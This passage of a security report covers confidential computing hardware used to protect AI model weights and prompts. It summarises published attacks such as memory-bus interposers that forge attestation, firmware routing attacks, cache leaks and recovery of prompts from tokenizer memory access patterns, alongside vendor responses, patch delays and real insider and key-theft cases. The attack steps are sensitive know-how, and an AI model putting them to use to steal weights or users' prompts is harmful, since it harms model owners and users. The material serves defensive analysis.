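BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars in value each month. Users send it their trades before the trades are public. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of the users without detection. They demonstrated this on an instance outside production, so no user lost money.

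Phala's dstack is a toolkit for running ordinary software inside TDX. The forged reports broke the guarantees for every application that relies on dstack, including the two with NVIDIA attestation. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a walkthrough of the toolkit, had already listed faked attestation as a threat and treated developers and administrators as possible adversaries. But dstack had no independent way to distinguish a real report from one signed with a stolen key.

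Secret Network, which had a market value of about $57 million, runs programs on private data. All its validators (the machines that process transactions) share one master key. The researchers took one node's private key straight from its SGX program, without attacking the attestation key, and used it to obtain the master key. Better protection for Intel's attestation programs would therefore not have stopped this attack.

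A network with a shared key also becomes weaker as it grows. If 50 operators each have an independent 1% chance of extracting the key, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The *Physical integrity* essay points out that correctness becomes easier to protect as a network grows, because a single honest operator running the same workload can expose a false result.

Secret Network replied that neither data nor funds were at risk. It had already added mitigations after WireTap, and it called the attack "effectively impossible" in a data centre with controlled access. It added that an outsider with a forged report would still have to redirect users to a fraudulent server. These points are reasonable for its own AI servers, which it operates in certified facilities, but the protection they describe comes from the building and from controls on who may join rather than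 from the hardware. Attackers can also redirect connections, as the relay and diversion attacks on attested TLS assume.

According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

### DDRop: making writes disappear

TEE.fail used bulky equipment that could keep up with the memory bus only if the researchers slowed the memory down, which an attentive owner might notice. For DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues built a compact board that runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to fit. The parts cost $159 per set when buying ten sets, not counting research or assembly labour.

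The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The interposer board blocks selected writes, so the memory keeps its old contents. Without a freshness check, the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the victim's software. The attacker visits the machine once and does the rest through software, but must control the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the server.

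A lost write can break the separation TDX keeps between virtual machines. Trusted firmware maintains encrypted tables that record which memory each machine may use, and it clears every new table before using it. If the write that clears a table is lost, the old data stays in memory and the processor treats it as a valid table. An attacker who prepared that data can give their own virtual machine access to any memory in the server, including the records TDX keeps about other virtual machines.

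In one demonstration, the researchers switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory and which TDX keeps off in production. TDX encrypts the machine's settings under a key the researchers didn't have, so they couldn't choose new values and could only corrupt the ciphertext, which then decrypted to random noise. Debug mode depends on one bit, so each attempt had a 50% chance of turning it on, and at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. The host then copied the victim's memory in readable form and restored the original ciphertext. The victim kept running with an unchanged attestation status, so repeating the attestation check afterwards would not have revealed the attack to the owner.

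To falsify the launch measurement, the attacker started their own virtual machine with a backdoor in it. TDX encrypts that machine's records under the machine's own key, so the attacker could write exact values instead of noise. They replaced the measurement of the backdoored software with that of a legitimate workload, and TDX signed the resulting report. The key broker in NIST's workflow would presumably accept it and release the model key to the attacker's machine.

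DDRop is harder for the defender to remedy than a stolen key. Intel can revoke a key stolen through TEE.fail, but in DDRop the key never leaves the chip, so the manufacturer would have to learn which machine has an interposer and stop trusting the whole machine.

### Which results depend on Intel's weaker mode

TDX's default mode, logical integrity, relies on access rules to detect tampering, without the tags that the optional cryptographic integrity mode adds.

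The attacker could switch on debug mode and read the victim's memory only in the default mode. In the other mode, tags let the processor detect tampering with memory encrypted under someone else's key. The false launch measurement worked in both modes because the attacker was altering their own machine's records, where the tags are valid.

In *More Information on Encrypted Memory Frameworks for Intel Confidential Computing*, Intel (2025) responded to Battering RAM by recommending the stronger mode as additional protection against attacks that make two addresses point to the same memory. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 with performance cores. An owner whose model is already running on a shared server has good reason to insist on it, but it is much less help to an owner who is using an attestation report to decide whether to send the model at all.

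AMD's results differ from Intel's in each of the attacks:

| Attack | Memory | Parts | Result on Intel | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX signing key stolen, reports forged | SGX only |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Any SGX memory read and written | False attestation for a SEV-SNP machine |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Certification key stolen, SGX and TDX reports forged | A program's signing keys stolen from a confidential virtual machine |
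| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 | Victim's memory read (default mode only), false launch measurement (both modes) | Old data passed off as current in a SEV-SNP machine |

On DDR5, researchers have forged Intel attestation, but against AMD they have only stolen a program's keys and interfered with its memory. That difference matters to someone choosing a server today, but it doesn't guarantee that AMD attestation will hold, since Battering RAM falsified it on older memory.

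All four sets of parts fit the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur attacker, but developing DDRop took nine researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google. The team is publishing its designs, so later attackers can skip that work. They would still need access to the rack and control of the host software, which are harder to get than $159 worth of parts. An insider, whom RAND places at OC3, is most likely to have both.

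### The vendors' reply

Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel did not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it kept the same position after TEE.fail. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, and it gives the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to the kind of attack Battering RAM uses.

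A vendor may still fix a flaw that it considers outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that required physical access and fell outside the threat model, but AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025. Firmware updates can't fix the memory bus attacks, at least on Intel processors. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine.

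The vendors' position is an honest account of what the chips can do, but it fits badly with how companies sell the technology. Intel's *Platform Security Report* (2026) advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. BuilderNet's *Verifiable system integrity*, written for users, states that TEEs ensure "at a hardware level" that data does not leak to the machine's operator. Targon describes a marketplace that runs TDX and NVIDIA confidential computing on machines belonging to outside providers. In all these cases someone other than the customer physically controls the machine, and in the marketplace the customer may never have heard of them.

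Much of the confusion comes from the word "operator", which can mean a remote administrator or the company that owns the server. None of the four attacks helps a remote administrator unless a colleague visits the rack, so hardware confidentiality offers real protection there. The owner, however, can fit an interposer at any time. Intel advises customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, which in practice means trusting the owner.

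The *Physical integrity* essay quotes a more modest defence of the technology from Dionna Glaze, who worked on it at Google until 2025. Glaze thinks that removing the host from the trust boundary was a bad aim, and that the purpose is to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data. Glaze adds that one whistleblower could ruin a provider that ordered its staff to steal. This argument is persuasive for a large cloud company acting as a company, but less so for an anonymous host with little reputation to lose, or for a spy who has recruited one technician and doesn't need the company's consent.

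### Proving where the machine is

If a chip's security features can't stop attacks by its owner, the customer needs to know who the owner is. Intel's proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement would add proof of ownership to attestation. As Flashbots describes it, a cloud provider records the permanent identities of the processors it buys. Each assembled server also generates its own identity when it first starts, and the provider signs a statement that the server with this identity belongs to its fleet. The customer then checks that the identity in the attestation report matches one the provider has signed for.

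This would stop someone from passing off a server in a basement as part of a reputable data centre. It would also help after a key theft, because a factory reset gives the server a new identity and makes the old endorsement useless. But the endorsement records who owns the server, and the server can still be moved. A thief who steals an endorsed server and doesn't reset it keeps a valid identity until the endorsement expires or the provider revokes it. A dishonest provider could also deliberately hand over endorsed servers. An insider who fits an interposer inside the right building passes the check too, because the server hasn't left the data centre.

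The endorsement also does not check the hypervisor. Flashbots has designed a heavier protocol, Data Center Execution Assurance, that covers more of it. The protocol combines the processor's attestation with a report from a separate security chip, or a virtual version of one, that the provider vouches for. The two reports must match on what the server loaded at startup, which exposes an attacker who combines evidence from two machines. The version for rented physical servers also measures the host software. Flashbots has a prototype on Google Cloud, but other providers would have to expose security features that many withhold. The protocol still relies on the provider not to attack its own hardware.

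Deployment has been slow. When *Physical integrity* surveyed the market in 2026, Intel's endorsement tools had not shipped and nobody had announced an equivalent for SEV-SNP. Microsoft Azure already signed a statement that a virtual machine was running in Azure, but the hardware's launch measurement described Microsoft's software layer rather than the customer's system. Google had no such statement for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines. It publishes its firmware, so the essay's author could run it at home and get a TDX report that looked the same as one from a Google data centre.

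Secret Network, Phala, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion have formed an alliance to work on an alternative called Proof of Cloud, in which people verify that a provider holds particular servers. The provider doesn't have to sign anything, but a person must check every processor, and a visit shows only where a server was that day. When the essay appeared, the alliance had no public registry that customers could search.

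### Lists of approved processors

Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule: a customer should release secrets only to individual processors known to be in safe places. Meta's log of its chips' certificates takes a similar approach. A list of known processors is the best available defense against the use of a key stolen from someone else's machine.

An attacker then has to reach a listed processor. If they do, the list helps them, because a key stolen from an approved processor still looks approved, and DDRop's false measurement comes from the approved processor itself. The list's keeper is also another person an attacker could bribe, and has to remove machines promptly when they are sold, repaired elsewhere or lost.

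### Restoring freshness

The lasting repair is to give server memory the two protections that counters provided in early SGX. A freshness check would stop DDRop and the replays in Battering RAM. Stopping WireTap and TEE.fail, which only read data, requires encryption that produces a new ciphertext at every write. However, Chuang and colleagues say that combining these protections with large memory needs more research.

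Any such repair requires new processors, so servers already in use will remain open to these attacks for as long as they run. Even with new memory encryption, an attacker could still attack the chip itself. AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to some of its products (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*), but these appear to be its Versal programmable chips, not the EPYC processors that run SEV-SNP. The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort, wants to go further with open chip designs and keys that the hardware regenerates from tiny manufacturing variations, which probing tends to destroy. Developing its signing chip alone is a four-year programme.

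## Laboratory attacks through software, and how flaws get repaired

An interposer attack requires physical access to the server. Other attacks require only control of the host's software, which an administrator at the cloud provider already has and an intruder might gain remotely. These attacks test the vendors' promises more directly, because a confidential virtual machine is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor.

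Researchers have found three main ways for a hostile host to get around the hardware's protections. It can stop the processor from setting them up, read data the processor leaves in its caches, or work out a secret from the memory addresses a program uses. Chipmakers have mostly issued updates for the first two problems and told programmers to deal with the third themselves.

### Sabotaging the start-up

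AMD's SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which lists each memory page's owner and the kinds of access that owner has. The table stops the hypervisor from altering a confidential virtual machine, and one of its entries protects the table itself. Neither protection works until the Platform Security Processor, a small co-processor on the same chip, has filled in the table. This co-processor also signs attestation reports.

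Researchers at ETH Zurich attacked this step in *Mior* (2026). An internal network called the Infinity Fabric connects the parts of an AMD server chip and routes each read or write to its destination. The BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, configures some of these routes. The researchers modified the BIOS to divert the security processor's writes from main memory to a graphics card they controlled. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they used a card because they believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and a card can return those values. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table was still uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table.

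The hypervisor could then rewrite the table. The researchers turned on debugging for a virtual machine whose owner had disabled it, then used the security processor's debug commands to read and change its memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied the launch measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless software. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on in both tests and did not stop either attack. DDRop had achieved similar results on Intel with an interposer.

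Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. A cloud operator has all three, and AI servers contain several graphics cards. AMD explicitly treats the BIOS as untrusted, so the attack falls within its threat model. An outsider who has taken over only the hypervisor would still have to change the BIOS, which could be very difficult at a provider that guards its firmware well. The researchers tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from the Zen 5 generation. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected, but they had no machine from those generations on which they could change the BIOS.

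A company that rents out a model would probably lose the weights in a successful attack of this kind. The virtual machine handles the decrypted weights before it sends them to the GPU, and it holds the session keys for the link between the two. A host that can read the virtual machine's memory can therefore get the weights without breaking into the GPU.

Mior is one of several related attacks. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* attributes them to a gap between the performance goals of interconnect design and security needs. Tom's Hardware explains that in Fabricked, a malicious BIOS skips two calls that should lock the routing settings, so the attacker can still change them after SEV-SNP is active. BreakFAST makes the security processor give the attacker access to the interconnect's controls. Staleus makes the security processor ignore newer data that is still in the main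 processor's caches. Both BreakFAST and Staleus work on Zen 4 and Zen 5. An earlier attack from 2025, *RMPocalypse*, exploited a short gap in the table's protection during start-up, when overwriting eight bytes could compromise the whole table.

That makes five published breaks of SEV-SNP in little more than a year, all exploiting the security processor or the routes it depends on. AMD accepts that Mior is a flaw in its product and lists new firmware for the security processor dated 12 August 2026. It planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Mior worked on firmware from both before and after the Fabricked fix, so AMD had closed one bad route while another stayed open. Mior is unlikely to be the last such break.

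### Reading what the processor leaves behind

*SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, describes an attack that reads data left in a processor's cache, the small, fast memory for recently used data. To save time, an AMD processor uses a micro-tag, a short hash of an item's address, to guess where the item is in the cache. Two addresses can have the same micro-tag, so the guess can be wrong. The processor then checks the full address and corrects any mistake, but by then it may have briefly worked with the wrong data. An attacker can detect traces of that data through timing.

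AMD had disclosed part of this problem in July 2025, as a group of timing flaws called Transient Scheduler Attacks. Researchers had exploited micro-tags that the processor computes from virtual addresses, the kind ordinary software uses. The SKYFALL team found that the processor also computes them from physical addresses and for its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address whose micro-tag matches that of data no software should be able to reach.

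A hypervisor can attack a confidential virtual machine by deliberately making it fail to start. By the time the start fails, the processor has cached part of the machine's saved state, and it skips the usual cleanup, so the hypervisor can read what is left. Researchers used this attack to recover a disk-encryption key and the contents of the machine's registers, which hold the values a processor is working on.

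The researchers extracted the key from a test machine whose kernel they had changed to pause while the key was in the registers. They say that in a real attack, the hypervisor could use the existing SEV-Step technique to advance the victim virtual machine in small steps until the key appeared. That seems plausible, but they did not demonstrate the whole theft against an unmodified machine. SKYFALL's ability to read the virtual machine's ordinary memory is very limited, so it would be a poor way to copy model weights. An attacker who wanted a model would do better to look for the key to the disk that stores it.

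The team demonstrated SKYFALL on AMD's EPYC server processors. AMD assigned it CVE-2026-40671 and lists a microcode update, also dated 12 August. Platform firmware is due to reach server makers in November. The 2025 flaws had been public for 16 months, but the attack depends partly on gaps in the fixes for them, so a customer who had installed every fix was still exposed.

A host can also interfere with a program without reading its memory. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, which affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. According to The Hacker News (2026), it lets a host change a confidential virtual machine's stack pointer, which tells a program where to find its working data and which instruction to return to. The host can then redirect the program. CISPA lists demonstrated attacks on RSA keys, the remote login program OpenSSH,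 and sudo, which controls administrator rights on Linux.

### Recovering a prompt from memory addresses

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into short pieces, or tokens, and looks up a number for each one. This usually happens on the CPU, even when the model runs on a GPU. Memory encryption hides the contents of the lookup table, but which parts the tokenizer reads depends on the text, so a host that can track those reads can reconstruct the prompt.

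*TDXRay* showed that a hostile host can track which parts of its memory a virtual machine uses on Intel TDX. The host cannot read that memory, but it still manages it, so it can temporarily block a page and have the processor notify it when the virtual machine tries to use that page. This locates each access to within 4,096 bytes. The host can narrow this to 64 bytes because its own attempt to use an address behaves differently if the virtual machine has recently cached the data there.

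The attacker must first find where each token is stored in memory. They send the service about 4,000 crafted prompts, as an ordinary user could, and watch which memory pages it uses. For Llama 3.2, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, this took roughly six hours. The resulting map stays valid until the program restarts, and with it the attacker needs to watch a victim's prompt only once. Frequent restarts would make the attack harder, though Hornetz and colleagues also describe mapping methods that need fewer prompts.

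They tested the attack on 500 single-sentence questions and scored each result with this formula:

*similarity = 1 − (edits needed to correct the recovered text ÷ length of the longer text)*

A 100-character prompt recovered with nine wrong characters would therefore score 91%. The average score was 91.5% for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Google's Gemma 3, after another language model had picked the prompt out of the raw output. The attack recovered 287 of the prompts perfectly with Llama and 316 with Gemma.

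The researchers also fed the models 500 fictitious customer profiles. Without using a language model to clean up the output, they recovered the full credit card details in 79.2% of cases for Llama and 93.6% for Gemma. For US Social Security numbers, the rates were 90.8% and 99.8%. Tokenizing one of the single-sentence questions while the attack was running took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

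These results come from a dedicated test program that ran on one processor core, with the model on the CPU. A busy server that tokenizes many prompts at once would presumably be harder to monitor. The attack in its present form would also fail against a model with a private vocabulary, but most companies adapt public models and keep their public vocabularies. Encrypting the weights does not prevent the attack, because the attacker needs only the vocabulary.

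Hornetz and colleagues found the underlying leaks on three generations of Xeon: Sapphire Rapids, Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids. In its reply, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that software inside the TEE can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels, and announces no fix to the processor. In its own *TDXRay*, AMD says that all the techniques are known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and recommends that developers avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. AMD responded in much the same way to a study of side channels on its own processors, but added in that reply, *SNPeek*, that Zen 5 has features that address two of the leaks.

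Intel had divided responsibility for repairs in a similar way before. TDXdown, from 2024, concerned attempts to run a confidential virtual machine one instruction at a time and observe each step. heise online's *Researchers discover vulnerabilities in Intel's Trust Domain Extensions* reports that Intel fixed one of the two flaws by updating its TDX software, while application developers had to address the other.

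The chipmakers' advice is technically sound but hard for their customers to follow. Companies move existing software into confidential virtual machines largely because the software needs no changes. Under this advice, someone has to know that a routine text-processing library leaks medical records, and then rewrite the library.

### What it costs to hide the accesses

The most thorough software remedy is a data-oblivious table, whose memory accesses follow the same pattern whatever the program looks up. When Hornetz and colleagues tried one, each lookup took 53 to 369 times as long. They consider this acceptable because a lookup still takes only microseconds, and running the model accounts for most of the user's wait when the prompt is short.

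In *OTRO*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the same figures as a sign that the method is impractical. They tuned a similar design and found that it made the whole tokenizer 19.3 times slower. Users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first word of an answer, and 5.1 times as long in the worst case. Moving the tokenizer to the GPU, where the host cannot see memory accesses, slowed it by a factor of 632, because GPUs are bad at work that branches differently for every input. The two teams' conclusions are compatible, since one team considers short questions and the other considers long production prompts.

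OTRO uses a less demanding technique, square-root ORAM. The program stores its table in a secret random order and keeps recently used entries in a separate store, which it scans in full at every lookup. If it needs one of those entries again, it fetches a dummy from the table instead, so an observer never sees it return to the same place. After about √N lookups in a table of N entries, it must shuffle everything again. A table of 128,256 tokens needs this slow reshuffle roughly every 358 lookups.

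Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by relying on the fact that a tokenizer never changes its tables. Their system keeps several copies of the tables, each in its own random order, and reshuffles one while others are in use. The GPU also starts on the beginning of the prompt while the CPU tokenizes the rest. With prompts of production length, three of the four models tested on a TDX server with an H100 produced their first word as quickly as they did without protection. The length of the prompt is still visible to the host.

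Another proposal is to arrange the table with a secret random hash function. Hornetz and colleagues consider this incomplete, and Lee and colleagues think hiding the layout gives no real protection, because an attacker can rediscover it by sending test prompts. Intel could also change the hardware so that the host's accesses no longer collide with the virtual machine's in the cache, or let customers switch off the page-blocking feature, which many of them don't need.

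### Recovering weights

TDXRay recovers what users type. *HyperTheft* (2024), by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, targeted the model instead. It exploited the leak from deterministic encryption on AMD's SEV, which let the hypervisor read the ciphertext. The researchers trained a neural network to turn the changing ciphertexts into weights that would make a copy behave like the victim model.

HyperTheft doesn't need a dictionary of every possible weight, because it aims for a working approximation, which may be all a thief needs. But the networks it targeted were far smaller than today's large language models, and most of a large model's computation happens on a GPU, where someone watching CPU memory can't see it. HyperTheft therefore doesn't show that anyone could copy a frontier model this way. Ciphertext hiding on Zen 5 can also stop the hypervisor from using this attack.

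### How much is known about the GPU

Published attacks on confidential AI have mostly targeted the CPU that NVIDIA's GPU depends on, rather than the GPU itself. One reason may be that outsiders can examine so little of the GPU. Gu and colleagues, who found readable command metadata on the H100, had to reconstruct the design from fragments because NVIDIA gives users only a high-level description. NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver modules and attestation tools, but most of the rest is embedded in the chip or available only as compiled programs.

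Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether NVIDIA had completely repaired the metadata leak. Reviewers whom NVIDIA hires may see more.

The lack of published weight thefts from confidential GPUs is therefore weak evidence that the GPUs are secure. Researchers have spent years analyzing Intel's and AMD's protections and still find new flaws every few months. NVIDIA's design is newer and more secret. A well-funded state can reverse-engineer a GPU as well as a university can, and has no reason to publish what it learns.

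### When the approved code has a bug

These attacks all defeat something the hardware is supposed to do, but an attacker can instead exploit the inference program, the software that receives prompts and runs the model. If a certain kind of malformed request makes that program run the sender's commands, the attacker can sign up as an ordinary customer and send one. The commands then run inside the TEE, where the weights are already decrypted.

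Attestation does not help, because the owner approved this version of the program and its measurement matches. A new report after the break-in would normally show the same measurement, since the intruder has changed the program's behaviour in memory without changing the measured files. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) makes a similar point about side channels, noting that attestation proves which software is running but does not limit what that software leaks.

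Repairing the program doesn't prevent the attack if the key-release policy still accepts the old version. A hostile operator can start that version on purpose, obtain the model key with a valid report, and then exploit the bug. The owner therefore has to remove the old measurement from the policy as soon as the new one works. Elsewhere in software, it is normal to keep the old version for a few weeks in case the update causes trouble, but here that would leave the model key exposed during those weeks.

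The chipmaker's own software can have bugs too. In November 2026, Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 vulnerabilities. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that the vulnerabilities included critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable. Customers have to trust much of this code, and many could not say which version they depend on.

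### How long a vulnerable machine stays trusted

Several parties must act to repair a processor flaw. The chipmaker writes new firmware or microcode, the server maker builds it into a BIOS update, and the operator installs the update and restarts the machine. Whoever writes the attestation policy must then set it to reject machines that lack the update. Only this last step protects a customer from a dishonest operator, who would have reason to leave a useful flaw in place.

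*SGX.Fail* (2022), by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, documented how slow repairs can be. In August 2022, Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a processor flaw that could expose data from SGX programs, but its attestation service kept accepting unpatched machines for months. Meanwhile, the researchers joined Secret Network with a vulnerable machine and extracted the master key that protected its users' private transactions. Three years later, several of them extracted the same key again with TEE.fail.

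Intel delayed because marking every unpatched machine as untrusted on the day of disclosure would have stopped services for customers whose server makers had not yet produced an update. The delay avoided that outage but accepted a risk of theft that might go unnoticed. A grace period is sensible for most customers, but it is dangerous for the target of a determined adversary, who can exploit the published weaknesses while attestation still accepts unpatched machines.

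AMD's fixes have followed the same pattern. Those for StackWarp were dated from July 2025 to April 2026, with the last coming about three months after the public announcement in January. For Mior, AMD had the security processor firmware ready three months before the November press reports, but the platform firmware for server makers was not yet available. Installing that firmware takes additional time, and AMD expected to fix its embedded processors even later.

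Customers can shorten the last part of the wait for a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a bulletin on a flaw that lets an administrator alter routing on some Zen 5 products, includes a column for the version value that identifies each fix in an attestation report. A model owner can set that value as the minimum and refuse to release a key to any machine that reports an older one. The model will then not run on machines the operator has yet to update. An owner with very valuable weights should probably accept that, and should test beforehand how much of the fleet would be excluded.

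If someone has already used SKYFALL to steal a disk key, even a prompt microcode update does not stop them from using the key. The owner has to encrypt the model again under a new key, and this helps only if the thief has not already copied and decrypted the file.

### What a patch can reach

Whether a vendor repairs a flaw depends less on the damage the flaw does than on whether the vendor promised to protect against that kind of attack. Mior and a memory interposer can both expose a customer's secrets. AMD wrote new firmware for Mior, but said after TEE.fail that it has no plans to address interposers on DDR5.

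| Weakness | Processors | Who can repair it | What a remote customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mior | Zen 5 tested, Zen 3 and 4 possibly affected | AMD, then the server maker and operator | Firmware version |
| SKYFALL | AMD EPYC | AMD, then the server maker and operator | Microcode version |
| TDXRay | Three generations of Intel Xeon | Developer of the inference software | Measurement of the new tokenizer |
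| Bug in approved code | Any | Developer and author of the key-release policy | Measurement of the new program |
| Memory interposer | Intel and AMD servers | Only the designers of new processors | Nothing about the memory bus |

Attestation is most useful for flaws that software can repair, because it lets a remote customer require an update that the operator might prefer to skip. To counter TDXRay, the customer can also require a tokenizer that hides its memory accesses, if the provider publishes the code and its measurement. But version requirements can't exclude a server with an interposer, because it reports the same versions as a clean server.

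Software attacks scale better than attacks with interposers. Each interposer compromises one server, and somebody has to install it. An intruder who controls the operator's ordinary update system can send a malicious hypervisor or BIOS to thousands of servers without entering the building. Until security updates arrive and customers enforce them, the main obstacle is the operator's own control over who may change the software on its hosts.

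## Incidents involving insiders, stolen keys and permitted access

A thief who already has a login, a copied key or a customer's account may not need to attack the hardware. Four well-documented thefts suggest how much hardware confidentiality would have helped, on the generous assumption that the victims had used it and it had worked as designed.

In the table, "prevented" means the thief would have got only ciphertext, "hindered" means the thief would have needed an extra step, and "unaffected" means the same actions would still have worked.

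| Case | Access held | Loss | Time unnoticed | How it came to light | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's "miqu" model, 2024 | A customer's copy of the model | Weights of a 70-billion-parameter model | Unknown before the leak | The leaker posted the files | Prevented, if Mistral had supplied the model encrypted |
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | A key that could sign logins | Email from 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | At least six weeks for the email, unknown for the key | A customer's own alarm | Hindered at most |
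| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | An engineer's normal access | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and software | About 19 months | A tip | Unaffected |
| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Support staff's normal access | Records of at least 69,461 customers | Three or four months | Monitoring, then an extortion email | Unaffected |

### A customer with a copy of the weights

In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. According to VentureBeat, users noticed that the model used the same prompt format as models from the French company Mistral and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked the model.

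The leaked version was quantised, which means it stored each weight in fewer bits so that the model could run on cheaper machines. The smaller file was also quick to copy. At four bits per weight, for example, 70 billion weights take up 35 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under five minutes.

Mistral had given its customer weights that the customer's staff could read, so the employee could copy them without breaking any protection. With a workflow like NIST's, Mistral could have sent the model encrypted and released the key only to an attested TEE on the customer's server. The employee could still have used the model, but the copied file would have been useless to anyone on 4chan. Hardware confidentiality addresses this theft better than the other three.

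Hardware confidentiality would have prevented the leak only if Mistral, not the customer, had controlled the key-release policy. Even then, the server would have been in the customer's building, where someone could fit an interposer. An employee who leaks a model out of enthusiasm probably wouldn't do that, but a competitor posing as a customer might.

Mistral may not have thought the protection worth the effort. Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 and "distributed quite openly". He responded to the upload by suggesting that the poster might consider attribution. The leaked copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise its model and trace a leak, but not retrieve the files. By the time Mensch confirmed the leak, someone had already made an unquantised version.

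### Microsoft's stolen signing key

The theft of a Microsoft signing key in or before 2023 is closer to the attacks on attestation. When a user logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token and signs it with a private key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the key can sign a token for any user the key covers, much as a thief with a chip's attestation key can sign a report for any software.

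The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft's software also failed to distinguish properly between consumer and business keys. Together, the key and the flaw gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The group read the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

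The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023. Microsoft had not noticed that someone was using its key. The department's analysts had written an alarm, called "Big Yellow Taxi", that flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alarm used a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, and few if any of the other victims had it.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, but still didn't know when the Board finished its review nine months later. Its leading theory is that the key was in a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory that a computer saves when the program fails) from the signing system, and that staff moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging. Storm-0558 had taken over an engineer's account in 2021 and could have found the dump there. But Microsoft never found a dump that contained the key.

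Even if the theory is right, it is unclear whether a confidential virtual machine would have protected the key. A crash dump taken by the host would contain ciphertext, but if the operating system inside the virtual machine wrote the dump, the processor would decrypt the memory first and the key would end up in an ordinary file. The outcome would therefore have depended on a crash-dump setting that someone would have had to consider in advance.

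A hardware security module (HSM), a separate device that signs data on request and is built never to release its keys, protects more directly against key theft. Microsoft (2025) reports that it has since moved its signing keys into HSMs and its consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, and says these changes help against the methods it suspects Storm-0558 used. An intruder who controls the program that requests signatures could still obtain valid tokens without seeing the key, though probably only while the intrusion lasts.

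The Board put more weight on ordinary key management. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. It delayed, then stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. If Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, the stolen one would no longer have worked by 2023. The Board also recommended that providers record every token they issue and reject any that is missing from the record, as Google does where it can. This would have exposed the forgeries even though their signatures were valid.

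Owners of model weights could apply both ideas to key release, by using keys that expire and a list of approved processors.

The case also shows that a determined adversary can try another route after losing one. Almost as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, it saw Storm-0558 start phishing for access to the same mailboxes. Google has linked at least one entity tied to the group to the attackers who broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009 and stole secrets from the security company RSA in 2011.

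### Documents an engineer was allowed to read

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, which first charged him in 2024, Google gave him access to confidential information about its AI data centres because he developed software for them. On 21 May 2022 he began copying that information to a personal Google Cloud account.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than two thousand pages describing Google's custom AI chips, GPU systems and networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While employed at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

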